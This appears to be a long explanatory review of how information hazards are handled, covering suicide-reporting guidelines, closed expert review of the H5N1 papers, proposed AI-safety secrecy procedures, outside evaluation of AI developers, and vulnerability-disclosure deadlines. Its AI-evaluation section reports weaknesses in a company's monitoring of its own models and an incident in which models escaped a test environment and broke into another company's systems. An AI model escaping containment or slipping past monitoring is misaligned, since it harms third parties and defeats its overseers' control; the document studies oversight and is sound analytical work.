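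*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies that compared suicides before and after media reports. Its main analyses used 20 studies with a moderate risk of bias. After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose by 13 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 18 percent) over a median follow-up of 28 days. When reports named the celebrity's method, deaths by that method rose by 30 percent (18 to 44 percent). Since total suicides also rose, the reports apparently did more than influence which method people chose.

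For suicide coverage in general, each additional article was associated with a rise in suicides of only 0.2 percent, with an interval from a 0.3 percent fall to a 0.8 percent rise. This is weak support for the view that the subject is safe to discuss, because the figure comes from five studies, mostly from one part of the world, which counted harmful and helpful articles together. The figure is also per article, so if the effect were real and compounded, 60 extra articles would raise suicides by about 13 percent, as much as reports of a celebrity's suicide.

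Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues caution that studies of this design can't prove that the reports caused the deaths. The results on celebrities varied widely between studies, and researchers may have left studies that found no effect unpublished. The review also excluded studies of reports about emerging methods that had been rare before the coverage, though these would have been the closest parallel to an idea hazard.

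Vienna is the best-known case of the media changing how they reported suicide. Suicides on the city's subway rose sharply between 1984 and mid-1987, and newspapers covered them dramatically. The Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention then drew up guidelines and got the media to agree to stop reporting cases. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) found that subway suicides fell by 75 percent in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a review of prevention measures, cites a later analysis that counted both suicides and attempts and found that the total fell from 19 people in the first half of 1987 to 3 in the second.

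If the underlying rate had stayed the same and the events were independent, a fall at least this large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 times. But if people imitate each other, the events aren't independent, and the numbers will vary more than this calculation assumes. The association also acted when the numbers were unusually high, so they might have fallen anyway. The same review found that the evaluation was well designed but couldn't confirm causality. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* found no research on reporting guidelines at any other single site. Vienna's agreement was also stricter than most guidelines, so if it did cause the fall, that supports not reporting individual cases more than it supports reporting them carefully.

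The most recent review, *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026), combined 15 studies of the guidelines' effects from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, articles were 33 percent more likely to leave out the method, but no more likely to avoid prominent or repeated coverage. Only three studies measured suicides. Their combined estimate was a 3 percent fall, with an interval from a 16 percent fall to an 11 percent rise. Guidelines therefore seem to persuade some journalists to omit details, but nobody has yet reliably shown how many deaths this prevents. Scotti Requena and colleagues think guidelines work better when journalists help write and promote them. In Austria, the effect was clearest in the regions where the media cooperated most.

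Forum moderators can adapt the guidelines for reporting suicide by asking for fewer details and a duller title, while letting people raise the subject and dispute the moderators' judgement. Under such a rule, LessWrong's members could have explained why they rejected Roko's argument. The evidence for suicide guidelines is harder to apply to dangerous technical methods. A suicide guideline can save lives even if some newspapers ignore it, because fewer vulnerable people see the details, but a single careless article about a technical method may give a determined attacker everything they need.

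### Rules for informal conversation

Most people who come across hazardous information are writing a post or talking to a colleague, with no editor to guide them. Forum writers have suggested rules for this situation and given sensible reasons for them, but nobody has tested these rules as researchers have tested the suicide guidelines.

Checking what is already public is a sensible first step, since repeating common knowledge usually adds little danger. A private search is better than asking on a public forum whether anyone has heard of the idea. One writer in Nonlinear's summary claims that discussing public knowledge is never an information hazard. Florian Dorner, commenting on the summary, objects that this excuses disclosure too easily, because something can be public in a narrow sense that hardly matters, like the lock-picking methods in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The same writer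 argues that if someone without technical training thought of a danger in only a day, experts have probably already considered and dismissed it. Dorner replies that they may instead have agreed not to publicise it.

People should also ask before sharing. The listener may not want the burden of a secret, and someone who knows the field may see a danger that the speaker has missed. Asking first has little downside, because a person who waits a week can still speak afterwards.

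The safest way to ask is to begin with one trusted person. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, someone deciding alone publishes a moderately harmful result 16 percent of the time. If she averages her estimate with that of one equally good judge whose errors are independent of hers, the figure falls to 8 percent, and only one more person knows. With three such judges it falls to 2 percent, but three more people know. Some writers recommend widening the circle gradually, which lets the speaker stop as soon as somebody spots a serious danger.

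A speaker should give any listener only as much detail as they need to judge the point. The invented attacker gained much less from hearing of a class of 100 methods than from a list of 20. In Nonlinear's summary, Kevin Esvelt suggests talking about imaginary technologies to persuade people that some knowledge isn't worth having, and he finds that an argument often still works when the example is made more abstract. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* applies a similar rule to experiments. Someone who finds a possible gap in the software that screens DNA orders should go no further towards a real biological hazard than is needed to show the concern. Demonstrating the gap with actual biological material could be a crime and could create further hazardous information.

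The last rule is not to advertise that a secret exists. Saying "I know a terrible weakness in this system but can't tell you what it is" gives an attacker a place to look without giving anyone else a claim they can check. It also invites guesses, some of which may be right, and can start rumours like those that surrounded the 2026 findings on encryption.

### Where the rules conflict

Asking for advice reveals that there is something to ask about. A person can reduce this problem by finding out who handles such questions before naming the subject. Groups can do better by making review routine. If a laboratory has someone read every draft on a sensitive subject before publication, nobody learns anything from a particular draft being under review.

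The errors of the colleague whom the speaker trusts most are unlikely to be independent of the speaker's own, so the estimated improvement from 16 to 8 percent is too optimistic. The first confidant is therefore best placed to say whether it is safe to consult others, and someone who has less in common with the speaker should help judge the claim itself.

A general warning is also harder to refute. If someone warns only that "a common technology" could cause a disaster, no expert can show that the warning is wrong. The speaker can often make it testable, without describing a method, by stating how much money and skill an attacker would need and how many people the attack could harm. An expert can then object, for example, that the skill is much rarer than the speaker assumes.

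Caution can even discourage people from looking for dangers. Esvelt advises against trying to think up new threats. This is good advice for most people, since an idea nobody has had can't leak. Dorner worries that if everyone except people who wanted to do harm followed it, defenders would have huge blind spots. The sensible compromise is to leave the search to a few people who have somewhere secure to report what they find, although outsiders then have to trust that those people are looking in the right places.

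The rule against advertising secrets is the hardest to reconcile with accountability. An essay in Nonlinear's summary argues that secrecy gradually makes organisations more wasteful and corrupt, because their leaders no longer have to justify decisions to outsiders. A note in the summary says the essay gives no examples, but the LessWrong ban shows on a small scale how a bad decision can last for years when people are forbidden to discuss it. A forum can publish its rule for removing hazardous posts, the way to appeal and the number of posts it removed last year. Readers then know that the moderators are withholding some things, without learning where to find them.

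Individuals can use a similar policy when somebody asks whether they are hiding something. Lying would damage trust in everything else they say, and refusing to answer may confirm the suspicion. An answer such as "I don't discuss details of that subject" gives little away, but only if they also use it when they have nothing to hide.

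## Review by a closed group of experts

People who discuss a threat without knowing its details can't check whether those details are correct or as dangerous as their holders believe. In a closed review, a few selected people read everything, agree not to share it, and give a verdict that everyone else has to take largely on trust. How much trust the verdict deserves depends on choices the organisers make before the review begins.

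### Setting up a review

People whose work is under review often choose the reviewers themselves, since nobody else knows the work exists, and they tend to think of colleagues they already trust. A journal or funding agency can choose instead, but this may change little in a small field. The chairman of the horsepox committee, for example, knew the lead scientist well. Organisers could also draw names by lot from a list of vetted people, though this would sacrifice some expertise.

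The reviewers also need to be told what to assess. A virologist may be well qualified to judge whether a result is correct, but much less qualified to judge how much it would help an attacker or whether a journal should publish it. A narrow question can get a true but misleading answer. The horsepox committee found nothing new in the paper that was specific to making smallpox, but that finding did not settle whether the paper would encourage people to try.

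Some panels only advise, while others make the decision. Advisers can speak more freely, but an editor or official can ignore their advice or use it to avoid responsibility. If a panel makes the decision and every member must approve, five fairly good reviewers can suppress a valuable result more often than not. This is much less likely with a majority vote.

The organisers must also choose whether to record and publish the names, the vote and the reasons, or only the outcome. They can allow appeals from the authors alone, or from outsiders too. They should nearly always set a date for reviewing the restriction, because the danger changes as defenders prepare and other people find the same thing. Without a date, a restriction tends to last because somebody has to act to lift it.

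### How much a majority is worth

Suppose five reviewers judge whether a result is too dangerous to publish, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.84.$$

If five experts are each right 70 percent of the time and all make the same mistakes, the panel is also right 70 percent of the time. Consulting five experts instead of one then doesn't make the review more accurate, but it means four more people could leak the information.

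Adding reviewers improves accuracy only if they don't all make the same mistakes. A majority of fifteen independent reviewers would be right 95 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for fifteen who err together. If each reviewer has a 2 percent chance of leaking, expanding the panel from five to fifteen also raises the chance of a leak from 10 to 26 percent.

Most panels fall somewhere in between. Suppose three of the five experts trained together and always agree. They form a majority, so the panel is right 70 percent of the time whoever fills the other two seats. If only two always agree and the rest are independent, the panel is right 78 percent of the time. One or two outsiders on a panel of like-minded insiders can't outvote them, so they can change the result only by persuading somebody or by dissenting where other people can see it.

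It is also worth publishing the count, as the figures for five independent reviewers show:

| Vote | How often it happens | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

A 3–2 verdict is no stronger evidence than one reviewer's opinion. A unanimous verdict is strong evidence if the reviewers' errors are independent. But reviewers who share every mistake are always unanimous, and in this example they are wrong 30 percent of the time. Someone who hears only that "the panel agreed" can't tell these cases apart without knowing who was on the panel.

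### The H5N1 papers

The best-known closed review in biology concerned two 2011 papers on the spread of H5N1 bird flu between mammals. One came from Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both teams. Fouchier described his result at a conference that September, before any security panel had read the manuscript.

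The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of scientists and security experts that it appoints, whether the journals should print the papers. The board could only advise. In December 2011 it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted the government to find a way to get the full papers to people who needed them, such as the health officials who watch for dangerous strains. The editor of *Science* said his journal's cooperation would depend on such a plan. In January, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, which ended up lasting about a year.

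The board had recommended a compromise that depended on a sharing system that didn't exist, and nobody managed to build it. Officials would have had to decide at short notice who needed the papers in many countries. Because the research was unclassified, the usual procedures for handling secrets didn't apply. Sending the details to selected foreigners raised questions under export-control law, and an American agency that held them might have had to release them under the Freedom of Information Act.

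In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers, including both lead researchers, representatives of the journals and the board's acting chairman, Paul Keim. The group concluded that publishing the papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing them in part. They doubted that anyone could set up restricted access soon. Withholding the results might also lead countries with outbreaks to stop sending virus samples abroad, which they had been doing under an agreement that promised them a share of the benefits. These are good reasons, but many of the participants worked on influenza, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 22 people with different backgrounds would have been.

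The board met again at the end of March. It considered revised manuscripts, heard from both researchers, and received a classified briefing. Fouchier explained that his virus was less deadly than early reports had suggested. This time the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some further revision. The majority judged that the revised papers wouldn't immediately help anyone do harm, and had heard new evidence that the details could improve monitoring of wild viruses. The government accepted the advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he had obtained an export licence from the Dutch government.

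Michael Osterholm, one of the board's members, disagreed strongly and wrote to the NIH. In the letter, which soon leaked, he complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers in a way that favoured publication. The NIH defended the meeting. Whether or not he was right, the same members can reach a different verdict if the organisers change who briefs them, and a published vote doesn't show that influence.

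The 12–6 vote also shows the limits of the arithmetic. If each of the 18 voters had been right 70 percent of the time and their errors had been independent, a majority of that size would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Nobody should be that confident, because the members had sat through the same presentations, so their errors were probably not independent. Some of their disagreement was also probably about values, such as how much extra pandemic risk to accept for better monitoring, and a vote can't average out differences in values.

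The researchers who favoured publication thought the outcome vindicated them, since the board had ended up approving what it first wanted to restrict. Critics thought the board had faced a poor choice because the government asked it too late, and they were clearly right about the timing, at least. The experiments were complete, the news was out, and the only options left were to publish everything or to publish papers that the people monitoring the virus couldn't use.

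### Screening by journals and funders

Few journals have much experience with this kind of review. David Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 journals for *Dual-Use Review Policies of Biomedical Research Journals* (2011), and 155 replied. Only 7.7 percent of those had a written policy on research that could be misused, and 5.8 percent (nine journals) had reviewed any such research in the previous five years.

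Refusals are rarer still. The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes several leading journals, received 13,929 manuscripts in 2002. It gave 313 of them extra screening because they dealt with especially dangerous organisms or toxins, and its full publications board looked at two. Even if the board had refused both, the refusal rate would have been about one manuscript in 7,000.

Almost all biology is harmless, so low numbers are to be expected. But the numbers would be about as low if editors failed to recognise the few dangerous papers, and an editor who sees one such paper in a career will not get good at spotting them. Although the figures are old, they suggest that a scientist with a worrying manuscript can't count on finding an experienced panel at the journal.

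The US government has moved towards reviewing projects before the experiments begin. On the day the H5N1 board reconvened, it published a policy that required its agencies to look for risky projects among the research they funded. The policy covered 15 dangerous agents and seven kinds of experiment. In a second policy, published in 2014, the government told universities and other institutions to set up review committees of at least five people and to give scientists a way to appeal against their decisions, but it gave the public no similar right.

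A broader policy followed in 2024. Under it, the scientist who leads a project first judges whether the rules apply, although that person has the strongest reason to find that they don't. The project then goes to the institution's committee and the funding agency, and the government department also reviews work that could create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days and to stop funding certain dangerous research in the meantime. The deadline passed without a replacement, which left institutions reviewing projects under rules that the White House had already decided to change.

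### Navaie's procedure for withholding results

The code of practice for AI safety research that Navaie proposed in July 2026 would require researchers to justify secrecy each time. A committee would have to meet for every restriction, with at least the scientist who led the study, a safety reviewer who had no part in it, and an outside expert.

A company may use its internal safety team in place of the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. For claims used to justify releasing a model or setting policy, Navaie asks for a standing body with recorded minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical experiments on people.

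The committee must complete and sign a five-part form stating who could misuse the material and how; how likely and how severe the harm would be; whether cuts or controlled access would reduce it; how much the researchers will release; and when, or under what condition, somebody will reconsider the decision. A missing part is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. This requires the people who want secrecy to justify it, even though a tired committee usually finds it easier to refuse publication.

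A public log then records that a restriction exists, what kinds of material it covers, how much is available, the date for reconsidering it, and who signed it. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the committee's membership, or a failure to lift the restriction after that date. A challenge leads to a second review by a committee in which at least half the members took no part in the first.

Requiring at least half of the second committee to be new does not guarantee that the new members can overturn the original decision. On a committee of four, two members may come from the original panel. If both keep their earlier view, the two new members can only tie the vote, and the restriction presumably stays. An odd number of members would be a simple improvement. On a committee of five, at least three must be new, and they can overturn the decision by themselves.

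The minimum membership has a similar problem. In a company, the scientist who led the study and the safety reviewer may both be employees, and the safety team can stand in for the outside expert. Adding one external reviewer still leaves insiders with a majority. That reviewer's influence would come mostly from signing a public log by name, which puts some of their reputation at risk. Navaie relies on this, and compares it to how medical ethics boards take responsibility for their approvals.

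The log could also create an attention hazard. Readers who see that a company has withheld a certain kind of attack learn that the attack exists. Navaie asks only for broad categories, which helps, but some idea hazards would need an even vaguer entry.

Navaie describes the proposed code as "not a validated intervention", and no journal or laboratory has tested whether the procedure leads to better decisions. A laboratory that adopted it alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid, so Navaie expects adoption to start with conferences and journals that make it a condition of acceptance, and with funders that pay for independent checks.

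### Outside reviews of AI companies

AI developers now use closed review for evidence about the safety of their own models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company withholds some of this evidence from the public because it could help malicious people, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Anthropic instead lets outside evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

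The evaluator has most often been METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, answered questions in writing and let METR interview its staff. One set of METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice an internal misunderstanding about whether its training methods might make the models' written reasoning harder to monitor.

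In May 2026, METR (2026) was more critical in its review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in the report didn't support it. The argument relied on a small survey of staff, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what Anthropic had first written. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, also describes the non-public material METR had received, including five passages cut from a public report.

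The clearest case of withheld evidence changing a verdict came in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing unintended aims was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one convinced them that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

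Someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured and had no way of knowing it. The reviewers could correct this by saying whether the examples had left them more or less reassured, without describing any. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed before publication. However, they worked only from Anthropic's report about itself, so they couldn't have learned of anything the company omitted from both versions of that report.

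METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers, though it could refuse individual requests. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but the team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

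In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore couldn't check much of the assessment, but METR could share its main conclusions freely and say where redactions affected them.

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Here too, the private version suggested a larger effect. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

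Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. His argument mixes commercial and safety motives for secrecy, which are unusually hard to separate in this case. Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down because of the danger. If he is right about the danger, a method that speeds up AI research is an information hazard as well as a trade secret, and the company would want to hide it for either reason.

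### How much the public hears

By autumn 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to give evaluators access similar to that of employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) explains how such arrangements could work and describes four levels of public reporting. The public may hear nothing about the review, learn only that it took place, receive a summary of its findings, or receive a detailed report.

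The second level, where a company announces only that independent experts have examined its systems, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the company gains credibility whatever the experts thought. A summary is better if the reviewers write it, but readers still can't see how the conclusion follows from the evidence.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months, covering the assessment's scope, the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company hasn't yet addressed. The company would see the report first and could remove sensitive information under narrow rules. The evaluators would keep editorial control and would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. METR did say this in its November assessment. Still, a long report without most of its best evidence gives the reader little more than a good summary would.

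The early trials were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The investigators couldn't question the model involved, and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Six days is hardly enough time to conclude that there are no problems, though it may be enough to find one.

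### Where closed review goes wrong

Critics of these arrangements object most often to the reviewed company choosing its reviewers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to the company and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks can't remove their supervisors.

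METR's record partly answers the concern that companies could capture their reviewers. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But its reviews in May, October and November all agreed that the risk was low, which may simply have been true. A sceptic will be easier to convince once METR has told a company that a risk is too high and kept its access afterwards.

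Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, and it works with evaluators besides METR. This removes the crudest conflicts of interest, but not the evaluators' wish to be invited back. Laws can help by making some review compulsory. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, though the developer still picks the auditor. Navaie suggests a lottery to decide which important safety claims get an independent check, so that a laboratory can't avoid checks on its strongest claims by presenting them as less important. Organisers could also choose the reviewers by lottery if enough qualified people exist.

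A panel that the company didn't choose may still share its assumptions. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Without the known rules that an accountant checks the books against, a reviewer of AI risk has to rely on judgement, and people with a different view can't examine that judgement if the evidence is secret. Closed review is easier to justify where a field has agreed tests, as cryptography mostly does, and where a panel such as the Cryptography Incident Review Group can check the mathematics.

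Cotra is right that a secret judgement is a poor basis for common safety standards, but the alternative in October was a public report whose readers didn't know that the missing examples pointed the other way. Until companies publish more, a fallible outside reader is better than none. Organisers can limit the damage from shared assumptions by including people from other fields and publishing the reviewers' disagreements. The METR team, for example, reported that it wasn't unanimous and gave the wide range of figures it found believable.

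Every reviewer is a possible source of leaks, and reviewers who hold several companies' secrets are attractive targets. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, somebody stole a key that gave paid access to public AI models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive and calls both incidents near-misses.

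Working inside the company reduces this risk, since the documents can stay on site, but it also exposes evaluators to secrets unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, and making them wait before they take certain other jobs. However, closely supervised evaluators may find it harder to follow an unexpected lead, and fewer good people will accept a post that limits where they can work next.

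The lack of an appeal is the easiest failure to repair. Fouchier and Kawaoka got a second hearing because the NIH asked for one, and their papers were famous by then. An obscure paper might have waited years. For AI companies, Charnock and colleagues propose sending serious unresolved concerns to the board of directors or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if that fails. This gives reviewers recourse when a company ignores them, but it does less for an outsider who thinks the reviewers were wrong. Navaie's public log is more useful to that outsider, because nobody can challenge a restriction without knowing it exists.

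Each appeal to new reviewers increases the risk of a leak. If five people review a result and a second committee of five includes three new members, eight people have seen it. If each has a 2 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak rises from about 10 to 15 percent. It therefore makes sense to guarantee one appeal and to allow others only when the review date arrives or somebody brings new evidence.

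## Delayed and partial disclosure

Besides publishing a result in full or withholding it entirely, a review panel can delay publication until people have had time to protect themselves, or release part of the result now and keep back the rest. Computer security researchers have the most experience with delay because they come across dangerous facts every day and had to agree long ago on how to handle them.

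### From private report to publication

Coordinated disclosure means first telling the people who can fix a weakness, then telling the public on an agreed date. Suppose a researcher finds that anyone can take over a popular home router by sending it a certain message. She writes privately to the manufacturer, explains the flaw in enough detail for an engineer to reproduce it, and says when she intends to publish. The manufacturer confirms the flaw, then writes a patch, tests it and sends it to customers. When the deadline arrives, she publishes the details so that other developers can look for the same mistake in their own products and customers who ignored the patch learn why they need it.

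The disclosure deadline usually holds whether or not the patch is ready. Otherwise a manufacturer could keep the flaw secret forever by never answering the researcher who reported it.

If she gets no answer, or if the flaw affects dozens of manufacturers, she can ask a coordinating body for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center's staff try to verify the report, decide whether to accept it, and then contact the manufacturer themselves. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack time.

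### Full disclosure against vendor secrecy

In the early 1990s many software vendors were slow to fix flaws that few people knew about. Frustrated researchers began posting full details, often with working attack code, on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. They argued that a vendor has little reason to pay for a fix while it can hide the flaw. Vendors replied that the researchers were arming criminals, and in 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy". The vendors were right that attacks multiply once a flaw is public, as Bilge and Dumitras later found, but they had no good answer to the complaint that private reports did not get flaws fixed.

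Until October 2000, CERT/CC published advisories only on flaws it considered particularly serious, according to IT World Canada's *U.S. centre steps up disclosure of security holes*. That month it adopted a compromise. In a message to Bugtraq, CERT/CC (2000) promised to disclose each flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not it had been patched, except in extenuating circumstances.

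CERT/CC still gives vendors 45 days before it discloses a flaw, though it no longer promises to publish everything. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC calls 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also rejects keeping flaws secret until a fix exists, because people who find flaws and see no prospect of responsible publication often feel they must publish on their own to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC will probably publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Before publishing, it may warn trusted experts, sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure. If a vendor disputes its assessment, CERT/CC also posts the vendor's statement.

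Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began its *90+30 policy* in 2021. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. If the vendor missed the deadline, the team published on day 90, although it could give a vendor that had nearly finished another 14 days.

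Academic conferences borrowed these limits. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) quotes the rules of two leading security conferences. For its 2025 meeting, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy advised authors to give vendors 45 to 90 days' notice before publication, citing CERT/CC for the lower figure and Project Zero for the upper. Authors could consider waiting longer only in exceptional cases, such as when the vendor had convincing evidence that the flaw was previously unknown and needed more time to distribute the fix. USENIX Security set no notice period but expected authors to tell vendors about a flaw as soon as they found it, unless they had strong reasons for delay.

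The USENIX rule is better in one respect. The IEEE conference let authors submit a paper before telling the vendor, so its reviewers could learn of an unfixed flaw before the vendor did.

### The arithmetic of an embargo

An embargo works only while nobody else finds the flaw. Suppose that other people find it independently at an average rate of *r* times a year and that a fix takes *t* years. In a very short interval d*t* the chance that nobody finds it is 1 − *r* d*t*, and multiplying these chances over the whole embargo gives e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. So

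$$P(\text{rediscovery before the fix}) = 1 - e^{-rt}.$$

If a fix takes three months (*t* = 0.25), the chance of rediscovery is about 2.5 percent when *r* = 0.1 and 39 percent when *r* = 2.

If the first person to rediscover the flaw is an attacker, it also matters how long the attacker can use it before the fix arrives. On average this is

$$t - \frac{1 - e^{-rt}}{r}$$

years, counting the cases without rediscovery as zero. The table gives both figures for a three-month fix and a one-month fix.

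| Rediscoveries per year | Chance, three-month fix | Average exposure | Chance, one-month fix | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 1.1 days | 0.8% | 3 hours |
| 2 | 39% | 19 days | 15% | 2.4 days |
| 12 | 95% | 62 days | 63% | 11 days |

At *r* = 2, cutting the time to a fix by two thirds reduces the exposure by about seven eighths, because an attacker has less time both to find the flaw and to use it afterwards. Much of a deadline's value therefore comes from making the vendor work faster.

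Faster rediscovery weakens the case for waiting but doesn't by itself make immediate publication better. Suppose that each day of attacks does ten times as much damage when everyone knows the flaw as when one attacker does. At a rediscovery rate of *r* = 2 per year, waiting three months for the fix does as much damage on average as 1.9 days of public attacks. Publishing at once does less damage only if it gets users protected within that time, perhaps by letting them switch off the faulty feature. The limit is less than three hours at *r* = 0.1 and about six days at *r* = 12. So someone who wants to publish an unfixed flaw has to show that publication would speed up protection a great deal, not just that somebody else will find the flaw anyway.

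Before AI models could find flaws, estimates of *r* varied widely. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of a private stock of flaws in a year, or *r* = 0.06. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found that others rediscovered about 20 percent of flaws in the Android operating system within 90 days, or *r* = 0.9. Attackers search popular software harder, so a single figure for all flaws would be misleading.

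### Deadlines in 2026

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced in November that Project Zero was abandoning its 90+30 rule. Language models help attackers find flaws, so an attacker is more likely to know of any flaw the team reports. The models also help attackers work out a flaw from its patch, so quickly that Silvanovich treats the time this takes as zero. On this view, withholding the details for 30 days after a patch creates "a false sense of secrecy". AI has also overwhelmed the people who write fixes. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it has no time to argue with each vendor about whether a fix counts.

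Project Zero now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. The limit falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. The main exceptions are flaws that attackers are already using, flaws that others have already made public, and cases where the vendor asks for publication. For now, the new rule can lengthen the wait. If a vendor patched a flaw on day 10, the details would have become public on day 40 under the old rule, but now they stay private until day 90 unless an exception applies. This is hard to reconcile with Silvanovich's view that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, though the new rule will no longer lengthen the wait once the limit reaches 30 days.

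Project Zero is moving gradually because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose users while companies were still improving their methods. Vendors also feared that their engineers would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones that had no deadline, and that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a steeper cut three days later. From January 2027, the company will give vendors 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90 for all. Anthropic reports that other people are rediscovering flaws more often as models improve, but gives no rate. It will agree to a longer timetable if a fix needs a change to a technical standard or the software runs in critical infrastructure.

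Silvanovich would not vary the deadline with severity, because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Comparing the harms of waiting and publishing partly supports this, since a severe flaw does more damage both if an attacker rediscovers it during the embargo and if somebody publishes it unfixed. Anthropic's rule makes more sense where developers can't fix everything, because the shorter deadline helps them decide which flaws to fix first.

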